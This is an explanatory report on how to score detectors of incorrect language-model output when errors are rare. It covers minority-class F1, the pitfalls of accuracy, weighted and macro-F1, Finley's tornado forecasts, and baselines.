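# Evaluating detectors of incorrect AI output when most of it is correct: minority-class F1 and worst-answer detection

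## What a detector of incorrect content does and how its results are counted

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write fluent text that is often mostly correct but wrong in places. A detector of incorrect content is a second system that reads this text and marks the parts likely to be wrong, so that a person can check them or a program can hold them back. Researchers usually call the errors hallucinations and the task hallucination detection. They test a detector by running it on text that people have already labelled and counting where its marks match the labels.

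The meaning of the labels differs between datasets. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks are built, distinguishes factuality (agreement with the world) from faithfulness (support in a document given to the model). A summary that adds a true fact missing from the article is factual but unfaithful. For scoring, an incorrect item is one that annotators labelled wrong or unsupported under their dataset's standard.

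### Pipelines, judges and uncertainty scores

*OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for building fact-checking pipelines, describes their usual three parts. A claim processor splits the answer into atomic claims, each stating one fact. A retriever searches the web or a stored copy of Wikipedia for passages relevant to each claim. A verifier then compares the claim with the passages and returns a verdict. Splitting can produce claims that can't be checked as written. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), a dataset for testing every step of the process, gives the example of a sentence saying that "it" does not have a king, which no search can settle until "it" is replaced with "Canada".

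A language model used as a judge can work without most of these components. Its prompt contains the answer, any source text, and a definition of the error to look for. The model then returns a verdict.

Uncertainty scores are computed from the model that wrote the answer. Some use the probabilities the model gave to its own words, on the reasoning that improbable wording goes with unreliable content. Others come from asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers disagree. These methods are convenient because they need no outside evidence, but Belikova and Rykov warn that consistency is only an indirect sign of factual support. A model that gives the same wrong date every time will get a low risk score. Related detectors use the model's internal values. Preiß (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, trained small classifiers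 on the numbers that pass through a language model's layers as it processes an answer.

### A flag or a score

Some of these systems return a flag, a yes or no for each item. Others return a risk score, a number that is higher for more suspect items. A scorer becomes a detector once someone chooses a threshold and flags every item that scores above it.

Many judges give both a verdict and a probability. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), each of six models had to say whether a response contained a given type of error and assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" that added up to one. The verdict was the label with the higher probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5 (exact ties aside). A user who can check more answers could instead flag every response with a "yes" probability above 0.2, without changing the judge.

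Flags cannot be converted back into scores, because a flag does not show which of two flagged items is more suspect. Huang and Lane (2026) wanted to compare very different detectors on *SHAM-Bench*, a collection of 6,461 model outputs in which people had marked the incorrect passages. Several of the detectors only copy out the suspect passages and give no comparable scores, so Huang and Lane used F1, a single number that combines two of the rates defined below and can be calculated from flags alone.

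### Spans, claims and answers

An item is the unit that gets a label and a verdict. It can be a token (a word or a piece of one), a claim, or a whole answer. Sometimes it is a sentence, which falls between a claim and a whole answer. A run of incorrect tokens forms a span.

Fine-grained labels are easy to convert into coarser ones. Huang and Lane count a token as incorrect if it overlaps a passage that the annotators marked, and they apply the same rule to sentences, so one marked word makes the whole sentence count as incorrect. Converting coarse labels into finer ones takes extra work, because knowing that an answer contains a mistake is not enough to locate it.

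A detector's score is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted. Text must be split into claims before the claims can be counted, and different splitters can produce different claims. When Wang, Gangi Reddy and their colleagues compared ChatGPT's splitting with that of their human annotators, the two produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. Two pipelines may therefore be scored on different lists of claims for the same answer. For spans, Belikova and Rykov give an example in which a single prediction scores anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the size of the annotated unit and the metric used with it.

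### The four counts

Once the items are chosen, each falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix, according to its label and whether the detector flagged it. Throughout this report, "positive" means incorrect, as a positive medical test indicates disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect by the labels | true positive (TP): an error caught | false negative (FN): an error missed |
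| Correct by the labels | false positive (FP): a false alarm | true negative (TN): rightly left alone |

A paper can treat either class as positive, and the choice changes the meaning of every rate computed from the table, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses. Preiß and Huang and Lane both treat the hallucinated class as positive. *Factcheck-Bench* reports separate scores for true and false claims, and the two sets differ greatly.

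Four rates follow from the four counts:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, π | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | share of all items that are incorrect |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of incorrect items that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged items that are incorrect |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of correct items that the detector flags |

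The error rate, or prevalence, is a property of the data and does not depend on the detector. Recall, the false-alarm rate and precision do depend on the detector, and each has a different denominator. Recall is the share of incorrect items that are flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that are flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are incorrect, so its denominator includes both correct and incorrect items.

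### How rare errors are

Published error rates run from a few per cent to well over half.

| Dataset | Unit | Share incorrect | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | word | 3.0% | Huang and Lane |
| ReFact | token | about 4% | Preiß |
| RAGTruth, questions with a source text | word | 4.1% | Huang and Lane |
| FAVABench | word | 14.2% | Huang and Lane |
| Mu-SHROOM, English | word | 32.6% | Huang and Lane |
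| Zhou, summaries | word | 46.6% | Huang and Lane |
| FacTool-QA | claim | 24% (56 of 233) | *OpenFactCheck* |
| Factcheck-Bench | claim | 24% (159 of 661) | *Factcheck-Bench* |
| FELM-WK | claim | 28% (147 of 532) | *OpenFactCheck* |
| HaluEval | answer | 18% (815 of 4,507) | *OpenFactCheck* |
| Factcheck-Bench | answer | 65% (61 of 94) | *Factcheck-Bench* |

Narrower detection targets are even rarer. In one test in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), a paper on detecting incorrect spans, only 2.4% of tokens begin an incorrect span.

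Much of the spread comes from the choice of unit. The table's two rows for *Factcheck-Bench* use the same ChatGPT answers from 2023. About a quarter of the claims are false, but nearly two thirds of the answers contain a factual error. An answer counts as incorrect if any of its claims is incorrect, so the rate rises as the unit gets larger. If each claim is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, an answer with ten claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, has an 18% chance of containing an error.

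Real errors bunch together, which slows the climb. *Factcheck-Bench* has about seven claims to an answer, and at a 24% error rate the formula predicts that some 85% of answers would contain a false one. The annotators found false claims in 53 of the 94, or 56%, with six answers holding more than five incorrect claims each. (The count of 61 in the table is higher because it takes in answers whose claims nobody could verify.)

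The rest of the spread has more to do with how people built the datasets. Preiß's figure of 4% comes from ReFact, whose makers planted false facts in answers from a science forum, so it reflects how much text they chose to alter. Wang, Gangi Reddy and their colleagues wanted answers that contained mistakes, so they gathered hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter, wrote further questions themselves, and from a larger question set kept only answers in which an automatic checker found support for fewer than a fifth of the claims. Of the 39 answers to the questions they had collected themselves, 38 were false, as were 8 of the 25 answers to open questions from the larger set. Neither share is a good measure of how often ChatGPT made mistakes in ordinary use. The Zhou data have a different problem, since many of the texts come from systems older than today's language models.

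According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a more recent model that has since been superseded, reported that in the company's own tests about 0.8% of claims were incorrect and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. An AI model with web access did the grading, so these figures are machine estimates, not human labels. If they are even roughly right, errors in use are much rarer than in most of the table.

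A single dataset can yield several error rates. The annotators of *Factcheck-Bench* could not settle whether 30 of its 661 claims were true. The share of false claims is 24% if those 30 count only toward the total, 25% if they are left out, and 29% if they are treated as incorrect. A baseline that flags everything has a precision equal to the error rate, so it can be used to check the error rate in the detectors' test data. In *Factcheck-Bench* its precision is 0.19, so that rate was about 19%, lower than all three figures.

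The method of averaging can matter as much. Huang and Lane report that 10.8% of the words in SHAM-Bench are incorrect, a figure that pools the words from all responses. Calculating the share for each response and then averaging those shares gives about 21%, based on figures in the same table. The second method gives more weight to the short, error-ridden Zhou summaries, which make up 31% of the responses but far less of the text.

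### Three detectors and 1,000 answers

Suppose a company has a language model's answers to 1,000 questions, one per question, and human annotators have found 100 of the answers incorrect. Each whole answer counts as one item, so the error rate is 10%. These numbers are invented, but an error rate around 10% is plausible.

Three detectors go through the pile. Detector A flags nothing. Detector B flags 100 answers, of which 60 are incorrect. Detector C is freer with its flags and raises 240, catching 80 of the errors. Their confusion matrices, one under the other, are these:

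| Detector | Label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | incorrect | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A | correct | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| B | incorrect | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B | correct | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| C | incorrect | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| C | correct | 160 | 740 | 900 |

And these are the rates:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/100 = 0% | 0/0, undefined | 0/900 = 0% |
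| B | 60/100 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% | 40/900 = 4.4% |
| C | 80/100 = 80% | 80/240 = 33.3% | 160/900 = 17.8% |

Detector A flags nothing, so its false-alarm rate is zero and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is undefined.

Two out of three of detector C's flags are wrong, even though its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers it flags, is only 17.8%. This is because correct answers outnumber incorrect ones by nine to one. C flags a large share of the 100 incorrect answers, but 17.8% of the 900 correct answers is still twice as many.

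Whether C is better than B depends on who has to read the flagged answers. Moving from B to C means checking 140 more answers to find 20 more errors. A hospital might accept the extra checking, but a company with a single overworked editor probably would not.

Everything above serves a user who wants to know which items are wrong. A user who has asked a model the same question five times and received five different answers may instead want to know which answer is the worst. That requires only a ranking of the five, with no threshold. The counts above cannot show how well a detector ranks answers to the same question, because each of the 1,000 answers belongs to a different question. A worst-answer test needs several answers to every question, and it counts how often the answer with the highest risk score is also the worst according to the labels.

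## Why accuracy and overall F1 hide missed errors

Detector A flagged none of the 1,000 answers, so it missed all 100 errors. Its accuracy, the share of answers on which its verdict matches the label, is still 90% because it was right about the 900 correct answers. Many readers would take 90% as a sign of a good detector.

### The score for flagging nothing

The same calculation works for any error rate π. Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of items. If a detector flags nothing, TP is zero and TN is the number of correct items, so its accuracy is 1 − π.

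F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and its value depends on the class to which those two rates refer. For the correct class, the silent detector has a recall of 1, because it passes every correct item. Its precision is 1 − π, because that is the share of correct items among everything it passes. The correct-class F1 is then

2 × (1 − π) × 1 / ((1 − π) + 1) = 2(1 − π) / (2 − π).

A detector that labels every output correct has a recall of 0 and a precision of 0/0 on the incorrect class. Writing F1 as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) avoids the undefined fraction and gives 0 whenever the data contain any incorrect outputs.

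| Error rate | Accuracy | Correct-class F1 | Incorrect-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 24% | 0.76 | 0.864 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0 |

As errors become rarer, a detector that flags nothing scores higher on accuracy and correct-class F1. About 3% of the words in the RAGTruth summaries are incorrect. At that error rate, this detector scores 0.97 on accuracy and 0.985 on correct-class F1, while a perfect detector scores 1 on both. Differences of 0.03 and 0.015 are easy to overlook in a table of results.

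The three detectors from the 1,000-answer example score as follows:

| Detector | Errors found | Accuracy | Correct-class F1 | Incorrect-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0 |
| B | 60 of 100 | 0.92 | 0.956 | 0.60 |
| C | 80 of 100 | 0.82 | 0.892 | 0.47 |

Accuracy and correct-class F1 both rank C, which finds 80 errors, below A, which finds none. They rank B, which finds 60, only slightly above A.

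The order follows from how each flag changes accuracy. Compared with flagging nothing, each true positive turns a wrong verdict into a right one, and each false positive does the reverse. A detector's accuracy is therefore 1 − π, the accuracy of flagging nothing, plus (TP − FP) divided by the number of items. For C, that is 0.90 + (80 − 160)/1,000 = 0.82. However many errors a detector finds, it is more accurate than flagging nothing only if more than half of its flags are right.

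*Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (Velarde, Weichert and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated risk assessment, gives made-up examples with the same split of 900 negatives and 100 positives. One classifier finds 50 positives and raises 50 false alarms, so its accuracy is 0.90, the same as for flagging nothing. Another finds only five positives and raises no false alarms, and its accuracy is slightly higher, at 0.905.

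### The meanings of "overall F1"

Papers often report a single F1 without specifying the class or the averaging method. At least three different scores are called F1, and when most outputs are correct, all three can be high for a detector that misses most errors.

The correct-class F1 in the tables above can be reported by accident. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes F1 for the class labeled 1 by default, so a dataset that codes correct answers as 1 produces the correct-class F1 unless someone changes the setting. This score is higher than accuracy whenever a detector makes at least one mistake and has more true negatives (correct answers accepted) than true positives (incorrect answers flagged).

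Micro-F1 pools the counts of both classes before computing precision and recall. Detector B gives 920 right verdicts and 80 wrong ones, of which 40 are missed errors and 40 are false alarms. Each missed error is a false negative for the incorrect class and a false positive for the correct class, because B passed the answer as correct. Each false alarm counts twice too, with the classes swapped. The pool therefore holds 920 hits, 80 false positives and 80 false negatives, so precision, recall and F1 all equal 0.92, which is B's accuracy. Micro-F1 equals accuracy whenever each item has one label and one verdict and the pool includes every class. If a paper with several error types leaves the correct class out of the pool, its micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy and becomes much more informative about errors.

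Weighted F1, also called support-weighted F1, is the average of the classes' F1 scores, with each class weighted by its share of the items:

weighted F1 = (1 − π) × correct-class F1 + π × incorrect-class F1.

A's weighted F1 is 0.9 × 0.947 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.853. B scores 0.920 and C scores 0.849, so C, which finds 80 errors, ranks just below A, which finds none. The incorrect class has a weight of only 0.1, so failing on it completely lowers the score by at most 0.10. Recall weighted in the same way is even less useful as a separate measure because it always equals accuracy. A does much worse on macro-F1, which gives both classes the same weight, and on balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation.

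Weighted F1 does not correct for class imbalance, despite its reputation as a remedy. SciHal, a public competition in 2025, asked teams to check claims from the answers of Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant, against the abstracts it cited. The organisers, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025), chose weighted F1 "to account for class imbalance", as they explain in *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*. The phrase is easy to misread, because weighted F1 accounts for class sizes by giving larger classes more influence, which carries the imbalance into the score.

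Using weighted F1 did little harm in the easier of SciHal's two subtasks, because the organisers had already balanced the data by picking 65% of the claims at random and having a language model insert errors into them. Of the labelled claims, 39% were supported by the abstracts, 37% were contradicted and 24% were unverifiable. A system that called every claim supported would have a weighted F1 of only about 0.22, while the winning team reached 0.62.

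The harder subtask split the same claims into eight classes. Numerical errors made up only 2.9% of the claims, and claims that left out critical information made up 2.1%. A system that never recognised either kind would lose at most 0.05 of weighted F1, but it could lose up to 0.25 if the eight classes were weighted equally. Four teams tied at 0.47 on the test set, and that score doesn't show which of them, if any, could detect numerical errors.

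### Finley's tornado forecasts

Weather forecasters argued over the same problem in 1884. That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, stating for each period of 8 or 16 hours whether conditions favoured tornadoes. He then published the percentage of forecasts that had come true. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed, arranges the results as a confusion matrix:

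| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Had he forecast "no tornado" every time, he would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Two sources support these counts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the same four numbers, and the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts* gives the same totals of 2,803 forecasts and 100 tornado warnings.

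The monthly figures that Murphy reprints add up to these counts too, and they allow a closer look:

| Period (1884) | Tornado forecasts | Came true | Tornado cases missed | Finley's accuracy | Never forecasting a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 43 | 6 | 7 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| April, 8-hour | 25 | 11 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 10 | 8 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 22 | 3 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

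Finley was more accurate than a forecaster who never predicts a tornado only in the 8-hour forecasts for May, the one set in which more than half of his tornado forecasts came true. He caught the largest share of tornadoes in the April set, 11 of 14 cases, and that share is what matters most to someone in a tornado's path. But he also raised 14 false alarms in that set, so it was still less accurate than never predicting a tornado.

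The geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal within two months. According to Murphy, Gilbert called Finley's method a "serious fallacy" because it treated forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare. He pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would take no study of the weather.

Gilbert then proposed two measures. The first divides the correct tornado forecasts by all the occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed: 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. This ratio leaves out the 2,680 easy cases, as does F1 for the tornado class, which is 0.37 on the same counts. Gilbert was not satisfied with the ratio because its value depends on how common the event is. For the "no tornado" forecasts, it is 0.966.

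His second measure subtracts the hits that a forecaster would get by luck. One hundred tornado forecasts scattered at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which had a tornado, would hit about 1.8 times. Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator of the first ratio gives 0.216, and the result is the same whether the target is tornado or no tornado. Finley got 28 hits, far more than 1.8, so his forecasts contained information, yet accuracy ranked him below a forecaster with none.

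### The same problem in detecting false claims

Preiß encountered Finley's problem when he tried to locate the planted false facts in ReFact. He trained 18 detectors once each, combining six classifiers with three ways of marking where a span begins and ends. Only 4.4% of tokens in the test data were incorrect, so a detector that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 0.956. All 18 detectors had an accuracy of 0.95 or 0.96. Their mean incorrect-class F1 was 0.03, and for ten of them it rounded to 0.00. Two detectors made only correct flags, but so few that their recall rounded to zero.

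Preiß then added a conditional random field, which chooses the labels for a whole sequence together instead of one token at a time. Mean F1 rose to 0.22, and the best detector reached 0.35 and found 27% of the incorrect tokens. Accuracy stayed between 0.95 and 0.96 throughout, and the best detector had lower accuracy (0.95) than one that found essentially none of the incorrect tokens (0.96). Preiß used F1 as his main measure and concluded that his method did not locate the false passages precisely, despite its high accuracy.

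Accuracy can also hide a large difference between two detectors that both work to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested small language models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, using sentences retrieved from a source document. The models had to decide whether the sentences supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. Only 152 claims (7.5%) were contradicted.

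| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims found | F1 on contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.811 | 39% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.808 | 80% | 0.78 |

Llama labelled about seven more claims correctly overall than Qwen, but it found about 60 fewer of the contradicted ones. It made up the difference on supported claims, which were far more numerous. Weighted F1, computed from the published scores for each class, is about 0.80 for both models, so it doesn't separate them either. Lakshmi Narayanan and his co-authors used macro-F1 as their main measure for this reason, and Qwen leads on it by 0.79 to 0.72. All the contradicted claims came from one of the two datasets they merged and all the unsettled ones from the other, so some of the gap between the models may reflect the kind of text rather than a general ability to spot contradictions.

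*SemEval-2019 Task 8* (Mihaylova, Karadjov and colleagues, 2019), a competition that predates the current generation of language models, ranked its entrants by accuracy on imbalanced data. Teams had to sort human-written answers from an online forum for residents of Qatar into true, false and non-factual. The non-factual class included opinions, replies that did not address the question and statements nobody could verify. The organisers report that none of the eleven teams beat a baseline that called every answer non-factual. The baseline's accuracy was 0.830, and the best team's was 0.815.

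The baseline's reported accuracy of 0.830 may be wrong. The organisers' table of labels lists 231 of the 310 test answers as non-factual, which would give the baseline an accuracy of 0.745. Its reported macro-F1 of 0.285 is consistent with 0.745 but not with 0.830. If 0.745 is correct, two teams did beat the baseline.

Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the entries. The baseline found none of the 45 false answers, which a fact-checker is meant to find, and six of the eleven teams beat it on macro-F1. The team that came second on accuracy, with 0.791, had higher recall averaged over the three classes than the winner (0.64 versus 0.51).

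### When accuracy is the right measure

Another of Finley's critics, the philosopher C. S. Peirce, gave a formula for the average profit per forecast. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. The best argument for using accuracy is also based on costs.

Suppose a missed error and a false alarm do the same amount of harm, c. The total harm from a detector's mistakes is c × (FN + FP), which equals c × the number of items × (1 − accuracy), so the detector with the highest accuracy does the least harm. A makes 100 mistakes and C makes 180, so a company harmed equally by both kinds of mistake would do better to switch C off.

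A missed error and a false alarm are seldom equally harmful. If a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm, C's mistakes do less total harm than A's. If it does more than six times as much, they also do less than B's.

A false alarm mainly wastes the time of the person who checks it. SciHal gives a rough idea of how much, since Li and colleagues report that their expert annotators needed seven minutes per claim on average, including writing a short justification. A person who acts on a detector's flags has to check all of them, including the correct ones, so A requires no checking time, B requires 700 minutes and C requires 1,680. Accuracy then ranks the detectors correctly if a missed error does 14 minutes' worth of damage, twice the time a check takes. The total of checking time and damage from missed errors is lower for C than for A when each missed error does more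 than 21 minutes' worth of damage, and lower for C than for B when it does more than 49.

Even if missed errors and false alarms do equal harm, accuracy is a reliable guide only if the error rate in the test matches the error rate in use. Accuracy equals π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-alarm rate), where π is the error rate, so it can change with π even if the detector behaves exactly as before. Test sets often have a different error rate from real use, and sometimes from their own training data. In the Qatar competition, 39% of the training answers were non-factual, against 75% of the test answers by the organisers' count. The organisers explain that they annotated the sets in stages and chose to release everything they had.

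The share of incorrect answers in a test set can reverse a ranking by accuracy. If half the answers were incorrect, C's accuracy would be 0.81 and A's 0.50, assuming that C's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. At the 10% error rate of the company's real answers, C's accuracy is 0.82 and A's is 0.90. A company that weighs both kinds of mistake equally and relies on the balanced test would choose C, and would then have 180 mistakes per 1,000 real answers instead of the 100 it would have using no detector.

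## How to compute F1 on the incorrect class

A reader can compute the incorrect-class F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, from those two rates or directly from the counts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

In the 1,000-answer example, F1 on the incorrect class is 120 / (120 + 40 + 40) = 0.60 for detector B and 160 / (160 + 160 + 20) = 0.47 for detector C.

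The denominator is the number of flags (TP + FP) plus the number of errors (TP + FN), so F1 is the number of errors caught divided by the average of those two numbers. B caught 60 of the 100 errors with 100 flags, so its F1 is 60/100. C caught 80 with 240 flags, so its F1 is 80/170.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flags all 1,000 answers has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average is 0.55, which looks moderately good, but the F1 is 0.18.

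The F1 formula leaves out true negatives, the correct answers that a detector does not flag. Suppose the company adds 9,000 correct answers and B passes every one. B's accuracy rises from 0.92 to 0.992, but its F1 is still 0.60, because it has caught the same errors and raised the same false alarms. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, counts this among the measure's flaws, since both classes matter in many applications. He allows that F1 is "not unreasonable" for someone interested in only one class, and a person looking for errors is in that position. In practice B would also flag some of the new answers, so its F1 would fall as errors became rarer.

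### Van Rijsbergen's measure and F-beta

F1 comes from research on document search, where the positive items are the documents relevant to a query. Searchers don't care how many irrelevant documents a search leaves out, so a measure that ignores true negatives suits the task. Powers recounts that C. J. van Rijsbergen set out the measure in a 1974 paper and again in a textbook, and that two series of text-processing competitions, MUC and TREC, made it popular. The original quantity was E, for effectiveness, which equals 1 − F, so a perfect system scored 0.

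Van Rijsbergen's version has a parameter, β, for users who care more about recall than precision, as people do when a missed error costs more than a false alarm:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall) = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP).

He defined β as the ratio of precision to recall at which losing a little precision for an equal gain in recall would leave the user no better or worse off.

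In the second form of the formula, a missed error counts β² times as much as a false alarm. With β = 2, B still scores 0.60, because its precision and recall are both 0.60. C scores 400 / (400 + 80 + 160) = 0.625 and moves ahead of B.

Setting β² to the ratio of the two costs can give the wrong ranking. If a missed error costs a company four times as much as a false alarm, B's mistakes cost 40 × 4 + 40 = 200 and C's cost 20 × 4 + 160 = 240. Yet F-beta with β = 2 ranks C higher, because true positives also raise the score and C has 20 more of them. A company that knows its costs is better off adding them up. F-beta is more useful when people agree that misses are worse but can't say by how much.

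### Baselines to print beside the score

An F1 of 0.30 can be a good result or a useless one, depending on how common errors are. *Evaluation* (2020), a paper on the biases of common classification measures, criticizes recall, precision and the F-measure for not accounting for what guessing would achieve. Reporting the score for guessing next to the detector's score can address much of this criticism.

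A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). A detector that flags a random share q of the items has, on average, a precision of π and a recall of q, so its F1 is about 2πq / (π + q).

| Error rate | Flag everything | Flag a random half | Flag at random, at the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
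| 24% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Random flagging scores higher the more it flags, so flagging everything is the hardest of these baselines to beat. Random flagging is most informative as a baseline at the detector's own flag rate. C flags 24% of the answers and scores 0.47, while random flagging at that rate would score 0.14. At B's flag rate of 10%, random flagging would score 0.10.

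These baselines affect how to interpret some published scores. On Preiß's test data, flagging every token would have scored 0.08. His first 18 detectors averaged less than that, and his best one scored 0.35. In *Factcheck-Bench*, 65% of the answers are incorrect, so a detector with an F1 of 0.75 on the incorrect class would do worse than flagging every answer. A detector that scores below the baseline may still be informative, though, because one that flags only a few items, all correctly, also scores low.

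### The positive class and the two kinds of macro-F1

Changing only the positive class moves B's score from 0.60 to 0.956. Powers reports that developers of grammar software commonly raised their F-scores by making their programs guess the larger class. For example, a program would call "water" a noun every time, which is right about 90% of the time.

Macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight, but Opitz and Burst (2019) point out in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* that papers use the name for two different formulas. The first, which they call "averaged F1", computes F1 for each class and takes the mean. The second, "F1 of averages", averages precision and recall separately across the two classes, then takes the harmonic mean of those averages.

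| Detector | Incorrect-class F1 | Correct-class F1 | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.956 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.892 | 0.681 | 0.724 |

(For A, the table treats the undefined precision on the incorrect class as 0.)

C scores 0.04 higher under the second formula. Its precision is 0.333 on the incorrect class and 0.974 on the correct class, which average 0.654. Its recalls of 0.800 and 0.822 average 0.811, and the harmonic mean of 0.654 and 0.811 is 0.724. B scores the same under both formulas because its precision equals its recall in each class.

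F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1, and the gap can approach 0.5. One of Opitz and Burst's examples can be read as a very bad error detector. Out of 10,200 items, 100 are incorrect, and the detector flags all 100 along with 10,000 of the correct ones. Its averaged F1 is 0.02, and its F1 of averages is 0.50. The second score is higher because high precision on the correct class raises the average precision and high recall on the incorrect class raises the average recall, although neither class has both.

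The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raises its F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers its averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48. Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1 and ask researchers at least to name the formula they used.

Both formulas appear in the literature. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) defines macro-F1 as the F1 of averages, while *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) averages the F1 scores of the classes. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the F1 of averages has the advantage of correcting for chance. With two classes, random flagging scores about 0.5 on it unless everything or nothing is flagged, whereas the averaged F1 of random flagging depends on both the flag rate and the error rate.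 But the F1 of averages can't be split into a score for each class, so a reader can't use it to work out how well the detector did on errors.

Macro-F1 also needs a baseline, because Detector A scores 0.474 without finding any errors. That score approaches 0.5 as errors become rarer. Usmanova and colleagues warn that class imbalance can make a model's accuracy and macro-F1 differ by up to 20 points, and for Detector A they differ by 43.

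### Pooling claims or averaging over answers

When the items are claims, a researcher can combine many answers into one score in two ways. Pooling adds up the counts from all the answers and computes F1 once. Averaging computes F1 for each answer and takes the mean. The difference shows in four invented answers:

| Answer | Claims | Incorrect | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
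| 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/0 |

Pooling gives 7 true positives, 2 false positives and 3 false negatives, so F1 is 14/19 = 0.74. The mean F1 over the first three answers is lower, at 0.58, because the single missed claim in answer 2 counts as much as everything in answer 1.

Answer 4 has no errors and the detector correctly flags nothing, so F1 is undefined and the score depends on a convention. Opitz and Burst set F1 to 0 whenever a denominator is zero, and scikit-learn does the same by default and issues a warning. Under that convention the mean over all four answers is 0.44. It is 0.69 if the undefined value counts as 1, and 0.58 if the researcher leaves answer 4 out.

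When most answers contain no errors, the convention for undefined F1 can affect the average F1 more than the quality of the detector does. Suppose 90 answers out of 100 have no incorrect claims. If an undefined F1 counts as 1, a detector that flags nothing averages 0.90, the same inflated score that accuracy gives it. If it counts as 0, a perfect detector averages 0.10. F1 also doesn't reflect the number of false alarms in an error-free answer, because one false alarm and ten both give 0.

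Powers argues against averaging F-scores over queries or datasets at all. Recall is a share of the errors and precision is a share of the flags, so each has a natural weight for averaging, but F1 mixes the two. Pooling avoids this objection. The pooled F1 equals an average of the answers' F1 scores, with each answer weighted by its number of flags plus errors. Answer 4 has neither, so its weight is zero and its undefined F1 needs no convention. However, long, error-filled answers dominate the pooled score. Here Answer 1 has 16/19 of the total weight.

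Averaging F1 across answers makes sense if users read one answer at a time and every answer matters equally to them. Even then, a separate count of false alarms on error-free answers is clearer than an F1 that depends on a convention. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the mathematical models and program code that language models write for planning problems such as scheduling deliveries. It keeps 484 error-free cases in a separate set and measures only false alarms on them.

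### Detectors that extract their own claims

If a detector splits answers into claims itself, its claims may differ from the annotators' claims, which are usually called gold claims. An evaluator therefore has to pair the two sets of claims before counting anything.

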